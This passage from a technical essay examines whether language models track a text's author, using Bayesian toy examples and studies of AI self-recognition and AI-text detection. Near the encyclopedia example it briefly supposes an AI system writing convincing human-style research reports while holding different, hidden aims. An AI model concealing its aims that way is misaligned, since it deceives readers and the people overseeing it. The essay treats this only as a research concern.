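A predictor of such sequences therefore behaves as if it were updating a prior over hidden authors, whether or not anyone designed it to. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) applies this idea to language models, treating the next-item distribution as a Bayesian average over the hidden processes that could have generated the data.

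Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, build on the same theorem. The hidden parameter is a function of the infinite sequence. In the coin-like examples, it is the long-run share of 1s. Uncertainty about the parameter is therefore uncertainty about unseen text, and one can measure it by having the predictor continue the text many times. After a single 1, about 80% of the Ann and Bob predictor's long continuations will settle near four 1s in five, and the other 20% near one in five. These percentages are the author posterior, even though the model that produces them may store only a count. Ye and Namkoong's own example is a patient answering a psychiatric questionnaire, where simulated answers to the remaining questions show how much uncertainty remains about the patient's mental state. They describe their main observation as tautological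 and credit de Finetti.

The theorem does not apply directly to prose, because word order matters. Ye and Namkoong expect exchangeability only between larger units, such as documents or question-and-answer pairs, and they had to modify their transformers to ignore the order of the units. A person's product reviews may be roughly exchangeable, although the words in each review are not. In the theorem, $\theta$ is whatever makes the items independent of each other, so for a set of reviews it could be the product or the shop rather than the reviewer.

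### Describing a text by what could follow it

For text in general, the useful notion is a sufficient statistic, a summary of the text so far that loses nothing relevant to predicting what follows. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, begin with the version for the next token. A summary $s$ is sufficient if

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=p(x_{n+1}\mid s(x_{1:n})).$$

They work out what $s$ could be for several kinds of data. For independent draws from a source with unknown parameters, it can be a count or an average. If the source is one of a finite list, it can be the posterior over that list. The texts of Ann and Bob fit both descriptions, so the count and the posterior are each sufficient.

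Zhang and colleagues also trained small transformers on such data, and linear probes recovered the sufficient statistics. When they probed the state at the tenth number of a sequence, they recovered the sequence's statistics accurately but the nine earlier numbers poorly, which suggests that the network had summarised the sequence instead of memorising it. The probes could also estimate features of the posterior, but this is no evidence that the network had computed a posterior, because anyone who has the sufficient statistics can calculate one.

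A summary that is sufficient for predicting the next token may still lose information needed to predict later ones. The forecast itself always satisfies the equation above, because predicting one token requires nothing more. But once Cy joins Ann and Bob, a forecast of 0.5 no longer shows whether the author is Cy. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* therefore separates sufficiency for one token from the stronger requirement of sufficiency for the whole future. Under the definition in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a summary meets the stronger requirement if every function of the future text has the same expected value given the summary as it has given the full text so far. That paper calls any such summary a "belief state". In a narrower sense, a belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the process that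 produces the text, updated as the text unfolds. The author posterior is the simplest example.

In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) find the smallest such summary without mentioning hidden states. They start with all possible pasts and group together those that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. They then split each group wherever the probabilities for the next two symbols differ, then the next three, and so on. The groups that remain are the process's causal states, and they match the predictive states that Riechers and colleagues define. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no other summary predicts better, that any summary that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory, and that the smallest one is unique. They use "causal" only in the weak sense that one kind of event regularly follows another.

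For Ann and Bob, texts with the same $d$ belong in the same group. If the past is infinitely long, there are only two causal states, one for each author, and remembering which one applies takes 1 bit. So a method that uses only observable symbols finds the authors in this case. The uniqueness result determines which pasts a minimal predictor treats as equivalent, but not how a network encodes the groups.

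Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, go further and use forecasts as the state. They call a possible sequence of future events a test. A predictive state representation is a list of probabilities for a few tests from which one can calculate the probability of every other test. In their example, a marker sits on a row of five squares. One action moves it left or right at random. The other, a reset, sends it to the square on the far right and produces a 1 if it was already there and a 0 otherwise. The usual model tracks the probability that the marker is on each square. Two forecasts can replace these five probabilities. One is the chance that a reset would produce a 1 now, and the other is the chance that it would after one more random move. The rule for updating these two forecasts is nonlinear. With linear rules the method needs more tests, but Littman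 and colleagues prove that it never needs more than the number of hidden states in the smallest ordinary model.

Text has no actions, so a test is just a possible continuation. For Ann and Bob, one forecast is enough: the probability $q$ that the next token is a 1. Let $p$ be the posterior probability that the author is Ann. The probability that the next two tokens are both 1s is $0.64p+0.04(1-p)$, which equals $q-0.16$. Dividing this by $q$ gives the new forecast after a 1, and a similar calculation gives the one after a 0. The forecast is a third way to keep track of the same text.

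| What the predictor keeps | After a 1 it becomes | After a 0 it becomes | Prediction for a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior for Ann, $p$ | $0.8p/(0.2+0.6p)$ | $0.2p/(0.8-0.6p)$ | $0.2+0.6p$ |
| Count, $d$ | $d+1$ | $d-1$ | $(0.8\cdot4^d+0.2)/(4^d+1)$ |
| Forecast, $q$ | $1-0.16/q$ | $0.16/(1-q)$ | $q$ |

Starting from 0.5, the last row gives 0.68 after one 1 and 0.76 after two 1s, the same as the other rows. Each forecast is calculated from the previous one and the constant 0.16, and nothing in the calculation stands for an author.

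### When the forecasts determine the author

The table also supports the other side of the argument. One can recover the posterior in every row and, under a fairly mild condition, from any exact predictor, whatever it stores.

Write the author posterior as a row of numbers $b$, one for each author. Let $U$ be a table with a row for each author and a column for each possible continuation, whose entries are the probabilities that this author, having written the text so far, would continue in this way. The predictor's forecasts for the continuations are then

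$$f=bU.$$

If the rows of $U$ are linearly independent, meaning that no author's row is a weighted sum of the others (with negative weights allowed), only one $b$ fits the forecasts, and an outsider who knows $U$ can solve for $b$. Littman and colleagues use the same algebra in the opposite direction, from hidden states to forecasts.

Ann, Bob and Cy satisfy the condition once the forecasts cover two tokens.

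| Author | Probability of a 1 | Probability of two 1s in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Cy | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Cy's probability of writing a 1 is the average of Ann's and Bob's, but his probability of writing two 1s in a row is not. If the forecast for a 1 is 0.5, Ann and Bob must be equally likely to be the author. If each has probability $b$ of being the author, the forecast for two 1s is $0.25+0.18b$. That forecast is 0.31 before the text begins and 0.252 after ten 1s and ten 0s, so an outsider can work out that the probability of Cy being the author has risen from one third to 98%.

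The forecasts must be for whole continuations, because separate forecasts for each future position can be the same for different authors. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that can be applied to two imaginary authors. One writes D followed by either AA or BB, and the other writes S followed by either AB or BA. After either opening, A and B are equally likely at each of the next two positions, but the probability of AA is one half after D and zero after S. A next-token predictor supplies such joint forecasts, because one can add an A to the text, run the model again, and multiply the two probabilities.

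The condition fails when two authors would continue identically. Suppose Ann and Amy write equally many letters. Ann opens formally nine times in ten and Amy one time in ten, but after the greeting they write the same way. After a formal greeting, the posterior probability that Ann is the author is 0.9. But their rows in $U$ are equal, so every split of the probability between them gives the same forecasts. The formal and informal greetings therefore lead to the same causal state, and a predictor can discard the greeting without losing accuracy.

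Suppose the letters now end with a signature. The rows differ again, and a predictor that uses the greeting has an expected loss of 0.47 bits on the name, against 1 bit for one that has discarded it. So one token at the end of the text can determine whether keeping track of the author improves a model's predictions.

The condition can also fail when no two authors are alike. Suppose Dee tosses a coin before each text and then writes all of it either as Ann would or as Bob would. If Ann and Bob are equally common, no text is evidence for or against Dee, and a predictor could leave her out without changing any of its predictions. An AI system that reproduced the distribution of human text exactly would be an author of this kind. Desai and colleagues found AI-generated texts easy to pick out, which shows that actual systems do not match human text that closely.

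Recovering the posterior also requires an accurate forecast, especially when the authors are similar. For the original Ann and Bob, an error of 0.005 in the forecast shifts the recovered posterior by less than 0.01. If they wrote 1 with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the same error would shift it by 0.25. Longer continuations separate such authors better, but a real model's errors also add up over a long continuation. Recovery may therefore be useless in practice for authors who differ only slightly, even if it works in principle.

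These results make it implausible that an excellent predictor has no information about authors whose future text differs in ways that matter. They also show that having this information implies little about the predictor's internals. The outsider supplies the table $U$ and gets the forecasts by running the model on many continuations, so the posterior need not appear anywhere in a single run.

### No single position has to hold it

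Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, cite a proof that any optimal recurrent network, such as an LSTM, must hold all information relevant to the entire future in its running state. A transformer can reread earlier tokens, and Hu and colleagues prove that its final state need not be sufficient for the whole future. Their example is a language with two equally likely texts, ACA and BCB, which can be seen as letters by two authors who put their initial at the start and the end. The best predictor loses 1 bit on the first token and nothing afterwards. Hu and colleagues construct an encoder that matches this performance but gives the output step the same state after A as after B. That state is enough to predict C, but it does not identify the author. One token later, the encoder uses the first letter again and produces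 different states for AC and BC, so the last prediction is right.

This existence proof does not show that trained transformers discard information in this way. Researchers have added to the training objective to guarantee a compact summary at each position. Hu and colleagues add a second network that reads the text backwards, and train the pair to predict the previous token as well as the next one. They prove that if this training succeeds perfectly, the forward network's state is sufficient to predict the whole future. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers* pursues the same goal by training the network to predict its own next hidden state.

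In the ACA example, the author's initial is still in the text and in the network's first encoding of it. Shai and colleagues expect that, in general, the belief state is spread across the layers at a position. A probe on one layer at one position can therefore miss information that is elsewhere in the network. Interventions on a transformer are also harder to interpret because it can reread earlier tokens. When Andreas overwrote the starting state of an LSTM, the change persisted through the whole article, because the network had not stored the original information anywhere else. If an experimenter overwrites a transformer's state at one position, the network may infer the original author again at later positions from the earlier tokens.

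### Is "implicit" a real alternative?

Hubinger and colleagues, who raised the worry about AI authors, do not insist on a literal author variable. They compare their predictor to a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by conditional probabilities, and call its step from the text to hidden states "back inference". A commenter on the Alignment Forum called this framing extremely strong and did not expect it to be true. Hubinger replied that he did not expect a model to implement a Bayes net or literal back inference, and that both were "just conceptual handles for thinking about how a predictor might work". The commenter had already assumed this about the Bayes net but had been unsure how much the argument relied on back inference.

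The argument about authorship relies on the model's predictions, not on a separate author variable. If the text so far makes an AI author 90% probable, an exact predictor will continue as that AI would 90% of the time, however it stores that information. Whether there is a separate variable matters more for what one could hope to find or edit inside the model. Hubinger and colleagues consider nine possible internal structures and drop several, including a loose collection of heuristics, because they do not think these could support human-level ability. They are unsure how the remaining predictive structures would turn an understanding of the world into predictions, and expect that only interpretability research, not theory, can settle it.

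In the simplest cases, whether an author variable is explicit or implicit is mostly a matter of description. The count $d$ encodes the posterior for Ann and affects the predictions. If someone overwrites it with 20, the network will predict like Ann, and will keep writing like her if it continues from its own output. So $d$ meets the definition of an explicit author variable, even though its natural name is "ones minus zeros".

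When authors have several habits, a network could hold author information without keeping it in a single variable. Suppose Ann and Bob differ in ten independent habits, such as spelling, quotation marks and paragraph length. One network could keep a single running total of the evidence for Ann over Bob and use it to predict all ten habits. Another could keep ten running totals, each of which adds up the evidence from all ten habits but affects the prediction of only one. The two networks would give the same probabilities for every text, and a probe would find the author posterior in both. But overwriting the single total would change all ten habits, while overwriting one of the ten totals would change only the spelling, for example, so only the first network has an author variable that one could set to "Ann".

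Further training might also affect the two networks differently. Suppose developers fine-tune both on texts in which British spelling goes with some new phrase. The network with the shared total could easily learn this by connecting the phrase to that total. Ann's quotation marks would then make the phrase more likely too, although the new texts never linked the marks to the phrase. The other network has no shared total, so the phrase could end up depending on spelling alone. This is a guess about what gradient descent would do, but researchers could test it.

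A network short of space might plausibly use the shared total if there were two authors, but this is less plausible with millions. If authors vary in twenty independent yes-or-no traits, there are about a million types of author, but a predictor could keep just twenty separate estimates, provided each trait shows up in its own features of the text. More generally, Littman and colleagues point out that when a system is made of separate parts, the number of tests a predictive representation needs grows in proportion to the number of parts, while the number of hidden states grows exponentially. A predictor that kept the twenty estimates would have explicit variables for traits but none for the author as a whole.

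Networks can also make the same predictions on all their training text and different ones elsewhere. If Ann's habits always occur together in the training texts, and Bob's do too, then a network that predicts quotation marks from spelling alone can do as well as one that uses all the evidence. Given a text with Ann's spelling and Bob's paragraphs, the first network would predict Ann's quotation marks, while the second could split its probability between Ann's and Bob's.

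## The reply that style, genre and setting do the work instead of an author

A network that predicts quotation marks from spelling uses one habit of style to predict another, and it need not estimate who is writing. This suggests another objection, that the author may be the wrong variable. One version of the objection is that knowing the author is not enough, because what people write also depends on their surroundings, and another is that a predictor does not need the author, because recent style, topic and source already predict most of what the author would write.

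### Why an author is not enough

Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that large language models simulate one actor at a time, such as the author of the text. They argue that human behaviour is not well defined without an environment. A model of a doctor, for instance, cannot predict the next line of her notes without some model of the patient.

A predictor's information about a person also affects what it infers about the world. In one example, a text reports that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A predictor with little information about him might infer that he was moving back to his family. If its information included the fact that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might instead infer that there had been an earthquake.

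Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to represent the author's immediate surroundings in the most detail. They do not expect it to simulate the whole world perfectly, because each further detail improves its predictions less. The model must also represent how the text reached the training data, including when someone collected it and how they filtered it.

If $e$ stands for everything relevant apart from the author, the best prediction becomes

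$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\sum_{a,e}P(a,e\mid x_{1:t})\,P(x_{t+1}\mid a,e,x_{1:t}).$$

The formula still includes the author, so the argument only counts against modelling the author and nothing else. But when the setting also matters, a predictor can sometimes be accurate without identifying the author. Suppose Ann writes 1 with probability 0.8 at work and 0.2 at home, Bob does the reverse, and all four combinations are equally common. A text of mostly 1s is equally likely to be by Ann at work or Bob at home. The posterior probability that Ann wrote it stays at 0.5 however long the text is, yet the predictor can still infer with confidence that the next token has a 0.8 probability of being 1. To do this it has to infer the style, which neither the author nor the setting determines alone.

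### What the last ten tokens are worth

In the original example, where Ann always writes 1 with probability 0.8 and Bob with probability 0.2, one can calculate how well a predictor does with recent style alone. Suppose it is far into a long text but sees only the last ten tokens. If $k$ of them are 1s, then $d=2k-10$, and the usual formula gives its prediction $q$ for another 1. When Ann is writing, its expected loss exceeds that of a predictor told the author by

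$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{q}+0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{1-q}.$$

The probability of seeing $k$ 1s is $\binom{10}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{10-k}$. Multiplying this by the extra loss for each $k$ and summing over $k$ gives the average extra loss, which is the same for Bob by symmetry.

| 1s in the last ten tokens | How often, if Ann is writing | Prediction for a 1 | Extra loss in bits | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
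| 7 or more | 87.9% | 0.80 | under 0.0001 | 0.00000 |
| 6 | 8.8% | 0.76 | 0.005 | 0.00046 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.50 | 0.278 | 0.00735 |
| 4 | 0.55% | 0.24 | 1.025 | 0.00565 |
| 3 or fewer | 0.09% | 0.20 | 1.19 | 0.00103 |

The contributions add up to 0.0145 bits a token. Knowing the author improves prediction by 0.278 bits a token compared with ignoring the evidence, so the ten-token predictor recovers about 95% of the gain. A window of one token recovers 34%, five tokens 80%, and twenty tokens 99.6%.

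The predictor therefore does not need a record of the whole document, but its formula still uses ten tokens to compare how likely Ann and Bob are to be the author.

The result also depends on how much the authors differ. If one wrote 1 with probability 0.55 and the other with probability 0.45, knowing the author would reduce the prediction loss by only 0.0072 bits per token. A ten-token window would recover about 9% of that reduction, and recovering 95% would take more than 400 tokens.

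Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a general formula for the extra loss from ignoring such differences. If a predictor treats several hidden states as one, its best prediction is the average of the predictions for each state, and its extra loss is their average divergence from that average. The extra loss is zero only if the merged states lead to the same predictions in essentially every training context. Dalla Riva also predicts that a pressure towards simplicity will remove the least useful distinctions first. A model might therefore still distinguish legal from medical writing but no longer distinguish between two lawyers.

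### How far back real text matters

Real text often resembles the ten-token example. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took cases where a language model, given the full text, predicted the next token correctly and by a clear margin. They then cut the text to its last 32 tokens and restored the earlier text step by step until the model again predicted the token correctly and by a clear margin. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough.

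This method favours tokens that anyone would write in the same place, such as the second half of a common phrase. Information about the author often makes a smaller difference, such as raising the probability of one synonym from 30% to 40%. Vakilian and colleagues also measured how much context the model needed to reproduce its full probability distribution. Short contexts were still often enough, though less often than with the first method, and under a stricter standard many predictions in shorter texts needed nearly all of the text.

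Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that their models' average loss on web pages was still falling after about 10,000 characters of preceding text, although on poetry it seemed to level off. One explanation they discuss is a latent variable common to the whole text, which a model estimates more precisely as it reads. But they calculate that the text would have to be very predictable once the variable was known, with less than half a bit of uncertainty per character. Uncertainty about which of a few distinctive authors wrote the text could not explain such a long decline, since a predictor would soon identify the author. Names, facts and events that recur throughout a text are more plausible causes. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) proposes that the decline mostly reflects shrinking uncertainty about the text's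 own "effective grammar".

Researchers have also tested whether telling a model where a text comes from helps. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web pages preceded by different labels. The page's web address lowered the training loss from the start, but labels from a list of 24 topics and 24 formats gave no clear benefit. The opening lines of a page probably reveal its broad topic and format anyway. *Beyond URLs* (2025) likewise found that only fine-grained labels speed up training.

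A web address can identify the site, the subject and sometimes the author, so its usefulness to a model is not specifically evidence for an author variable. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), topic labels of two or three words, such as "gaming forum", worked about as well as web addresses. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that a model with 8 billion parameters did better on several tasks when fine-tuned with the author's earlier writing. At least for those tasks, the earlier writing evidently gave the model useful information about the author that it had not obtained from the text at hand.

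### When text can stand in for its circumstances

Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, states when text alone is enough. Let $Z$ be the circumstances outside the text that affect the next token, such as facts, beliefs, goals and the rules of an institution. The text is locally sufficient if

$$I(X_{t+1};Z\mid X_{1:t})\approx 0,$$

where $I$ is the average number of bits by which learning $Z$ would improve the prediction for someone who has already read the text. If $Z$ is the author and the reader sees only the last ten tokens, this quantity is the 0.0145 bits calculated above.

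Information about who wrote a text, and in what circumstances, can add almost nothing to a prediction based on the preceding words, for two different reasons. These facts may not affect the next token, as when any writer would finish a stock phrase the same way. Or they may affect it a great deal, but the text has already revealed them, as a thousand tokens by Ann reveal her habits. So when the preceding text is enough to predict the next token, a predictor needs no outside information about the author, but this doesn't show that it can ignore what the text reveals about her.

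Text that is sufficient on average can still mislead in a particular case. In Corielli's example, one hidden regime alternates strictly between 0 and 1, while the other is a fair coin. Suppose the coin happens to have alternated for a while, and an ideal predictor now gives the alternating regime a probability of 0.9. It then gives another alternation a probability of 0.95, but the true probability is 0.5, so its expected loss is 2.2 bits instead of 1. The predictor has still made the best use of the available text. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when Ann writes only four 1s in ten tokens.

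Corielli considers programming well suited to prediction from text alone, because much of the relevant information is in the earlier code, tests, error messages and documentation.

### Models asked which code they wrote

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) also used code to test whether models rely on surface cues when they judge authorship. Five models (OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4 Fast and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3) wrote Python solutions to problems from three benchmarks. Each model then saw one solution at a time and answered whether it had written it. A third of the solutions it saw were its own.

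Barkhordar and Thapa report how accurately models label solutions as their own or not. They use balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on its own solutions and its accuracy on other models' solutions. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, scores ranged from 49.4% to 58.2%. Grok had the highest score, but it labeled 72% of the other models' solutions as its own, along with 89% of the solutions it had written. GPT-5 never labeled any solution as its own.

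In another test, models saw two solutions to the same problem and tried to pick the one they had written. Their accuracy depended largely on whose code was longer. Across 14 pairings, it correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was longer. GPT-5 scored 82% against Grok, but always choosing the longer solution would have scored 97.5%. DeepSeek, which wrote the shortest code of the four models tested against all the others, scored only 29–31%.

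When Barkhordar and Thapa asked models to identify code written by a named model, some answers were consistently wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex correctly picked out Claude Opus 4.6's code only 7.8% of the time in a comparison with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It tended to attribute documented code to Claude, which would work for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Opus rarely documented its solutions. In prose, too, a feature that suggests AI authorship in one corpus can suggest human authorship in another.

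Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, documentation and type annotations, and replaced local names with neutral ones. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell to 45%. Ten of the 12 results they retested were statistically indistinguishable from chance, and the other two followed remaining differences in length. A simple trained classifier could still tell GPT-5's cleaned-up code from the other models' 93–96% of the time, so the code contained authorship information that the models did not use in their answers.

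This is good evidence that surface cues drove the models' answers, but continuing code is a different task. If a file has a comment above every function, a model should predict another comment above the next one, whoever wrote the file. The cue that misled GPT-5.3-Codex about the author's name would still help it continue the code. The results may also not apply to stronger models, since GPT-5 was the only one of the five that was a flagship model at the time.

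Desai and colleagues tested one such cue, the dates mentioned in a text, in stronger models. They changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, which removed the clue that a text might predate language models. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four of their verdicts on who wrote the prose, and at most four on who had the ideas. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, changed 30 verdicts on who had the ideas. Dates could still mislead Opus, however. On prose that an AI had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy was normally 80% but fell to 35% when it argued that the text predated language models.

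### Could a bundle of style cues be an author variable?

A defender of the author model can reply that an author variable may just be a bundle of correlated style cues. Suppose Ann and Bob differ in ten habits, each as strongly as they do in writing 1s and 0s. A predictor could track each habit separately, so that, for example, only past spellings affect its predictions about spelling. By the bound on the value of an author label, it would lose at most 1 bit per habit, or 10 bits per document, compared with a predictor given the label. If it pooled the evidence from all the habits, it would lose at most 1 bit in total. In a long document both losses come close to these limits, so pooling saves about 9 bits.

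Much of this saving comes when a habit first appears. After ten spellings but no quotation marks, the predictor with separate records loses 1 bit on the first choice of quotation marks, while the pooling predictor loses 0.74. So if evidence about one habit changes a model's predictions about an otherwise unrelated habit, the model is using something that connects the two. This could be an author variable, even if it isn't labelled as one, or it could be a genre or a publisher's house style, which may fix spelling and quotation marks together. To tell these apart, researchers would need to examine habits that vary between writers in the same genre and with the same publisher.

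Even a short sample can contain much of a style. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a test of how well models write in the style of particular people. A model with no personal information scored 22%, which rose to 50% when the prompt included the first sentence of the person's own post. That sentence contained the person's vocabulary, punctuation and tone.

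### Where style and author come apart

A writer who changes register changes style but is still the same author. Suppose Ann switches from her work style to her home style after 64 tokens. A predictor that counts over the whole text will adapt as slowly as if Bob had taken over, and will lose more than 70 extra bits. One that uses only the last ten tokens will lose about 6. Recent style predicts her spelling better here, but what Ann knows and believes has not changed, so an author variable could still help predict what she says. Setting also seems to affect whether models can identify a person. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 identified none of the Reddit accounts that had not posted in the same forum before, although it may also have seen less of their writing.

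A quotation reverses the advantage. If Ann quotes Bob for ten tokens or more, a ten-token window contains only Bob's words when the quotation ends. A predictor using that window will continue in Bob's style and again lose about 6 bits before the window fills with Ann's words. A predictor that recorded the outer author could return to Ann's style at the closing quotation mark.

A parody uses one person's style to carry out another person's intentions. A predictor that tracked only the style would continue the text as the target of the parody would, and might miss the exaggeration and the coming joke. Imitations also vary in how well they match their targets. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), AI-generated reviews came close to some authors' writing but remained clearly separate from others'.

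Authors who share a style can hold different beliefs, and asking a model whether it wrote a text may not tell them apart. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a model attributed a base model's summaries to itself about as confidently as it did its own, apparently because it could have written them. The model correctly denied writing human texts.

The authors in Andreas's toy encyclopedia differ only in what they believe, and an early statement can still help predict the text long after it has left a short context window. Suppose the A and B propositions are two large sets of equal size with no overlap. An article contains one B proposition followed by three A propositions, so its author must be the type who believes both sets. The next proposition is equally likely to come from either set. A predictor that uses only the last three propositions gives an A proposition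 a probability of 0.94, and its expected loss is 2.1 bits instead of 1. An AI system that wrote research reports in a convincing human style but had different aims would present a similar problem, because the only evidence of those aims might be a few statements far back in the text.

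## The reply that a model can hold author information and still misclassify

The obvious way to test whether a model tracks authors is to show it a text and ask who wrote it. A model could have information about the author, whether in an author variable or in a bundle of style cues, and still answer poorly because it fails at readout, the step from that information to an answer.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes readout from encoding, which is how information about the source gets into the text. Laubrock, whose German experiments are the fullest test of this distinction on authorship, extends encoding to include the activations that a model computes from the text.

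### How a readout can fail

Suppose the best predictor for Ann and Bob has read ten tokens, and someone asks it which of them is writing. It already keeps the count $d$, the number of 1s minus the number of 0s. To answer, it also needs a link from the count to the two names. Let $s$ be the log odds, in bits, that it gives to the answer "Ann" over the answer "Bob", and suppose

$$s=w\,d+b.$$

The correct values are $w=2$ and $b=0$, because the odds on Ann are $4^d$ to 1. Training on strings of 1s and 0s doesn't set these values, because the question never occurs in those strings.

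| Readout | $w$ | $b$ | Correct answers | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 0 | 98% | 99.8% |
| No link | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong link | −2 | 0 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Biased threshold | 2 | 25 | 50% | 99.8% |

The last column gives the share of pairs, each with one text by Ann and one by Bob, in which Ann's text gets the higher score for "Ann", counting ties as half. All four models predict the next 1 or 0 equally well, because that prediction uses $d$ but not $w$ or $b$.

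A real model's training determines which row describes it. If the training data contain few labelled examples, $w$ and $b$ stay close to the values other training gave them, so the link may be missing, weak or backwards.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people make such judgements, separates the last two columns. Sensitivity is how well a judge's scores separate the two classes. The threshold, or criterion, is the score above which the judge gives one answer and not the other. The share of pairs in the right order is the AUC, and it does not depend on the threshold. Laubrock converts it to d' with the formula

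$$d'=\sqrt2\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 50% gives a d' of 0, 76% gives 1, and 24% gives −1.

A bias adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change which of two texts scores higher. It can make a model classify every text as human, but it cannot make the model rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. If d' is reliably below zero, something about the texts themselves must be causing that reversal.

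### Biased thresholds and wrong links in practice

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an extreme case of a biased threshold. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The conclusion followed in half of the cases, but the model answered YES every time. Still, when a valid conclusion was paired with an invalid one, the model's score for YES was higher for the valid one 89% of the time. Subtracting one fitted number from every score raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well, mainly by moving the scores back to the threshold.

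Something similar happened with authorship in Laubrock's pilot work. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the AI chat messages for the study, but GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Opus at most 14%. Opus's confidence ratings identified AI messages much better than its verdicts did, with an AUC between 69% and 90%.

Moving the threshold does not help when a model links the distinction it has made to the wrong answers. In another test, Villuri and colleagues told models to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With one order of the options, a 4-billion-parameter model ranked only 3% of pairs correctly. It could tell valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but it swapped the letters.

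GPT-4 made a comparable mistake about authorship. Zhao and colleagues showed it two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by GPT-4. Its d' was 0.79 when they asked which answer came from an AI, but −1.11 when they asked which came from a human. The AI answers were usually longer, and GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer for both questions. Length was the most informative cue, but GPT-4 associated it with whichever source the question named. GPT-5, tested with its own answers as the AI texts, scored about 2 on both questions, so this failure is not inherent in language models.

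But GPT-5's explanations were less reliable than its choices. For example, it cited greater detail as a sign of AI authorship, but when choosing, it treated detail as a sign of a human author.

A base model may detect a cue without having learned which author it indicates. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) gave Llama 3 8B pairs of texts, one of its own and one by a person, and asked which it had written. On two sets of news summaries, the base model did worse when the texts differed in length than when they did not. Its own summaries were longer, but it treated the greater length as evidence that someone else had written them.

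The chat version of the model could recognise its own writing, but in most comparisons it would have done better by choosing the text to which it assigned higher next-token probabilities.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found more direct evidence that a model's predictions and its reports can depend on different mechanisms. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether someone else had supplied the opening words of its reply. To answer, the model compared those words with its stored states for the user's request, which held its intended topic. Replacing these states just before the model answered could reverse its answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey then split the effect of the replacement into two parts. The part along the directions that track surprise and entropy did not change the answer, while the rest reproduced the full effect. The model's explicit report therefore did not depend on the surprise signal,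 even though surprise affects how confidently the model predicts its next words.

Other judgements show similar gaps. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could classify queries by the capabilities they require. For 29.6% of the queries, a probe got all three labels right and the model's own answers did not, while the reverse happened for only 3.6%. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models could recall a fact about a person but struggled to classify it, for instance as an even or odd number, unless they wrote out their reasoning in both training and use. A biased threshold explains only some of these gaps. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), correcting for a model's preference for particular answer words narrowed the gap between probe and answer in judgements about geometry but did not close it.

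### Six models and three German corpora

Laubrock studied six base models and their post-trained versions, from the Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Apertus families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Except for some textbook summaries, the human texts came from sources that the models had probably not seen, or in one case could not have seen.

Students on a psychology course wrote the chat messages and had never published them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote messages on the same topics, with instructions to sound like someone in a private group chat. Laubrock cut every message to 25 words. The second corpus paired segments of local newspaper articles with versions by GPT-5.4, and the third paired textbook summaries with summaries by ChatGPT.

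Each prompt contained a text and asked, in German, whether a human had written it or an AI had generated it. Laubrock scored each text by the model's log probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human). Averaging over both orders of the options removed any preference for the one named first. Laubrock also trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt and tested them on texts from sources not used in training.

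| Corpus | Texts | Word-frequency classifier | Probes, median | Answers, base models | Answers, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 300 | 1.73 | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 103 | near maximum | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 238 | near maximum | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

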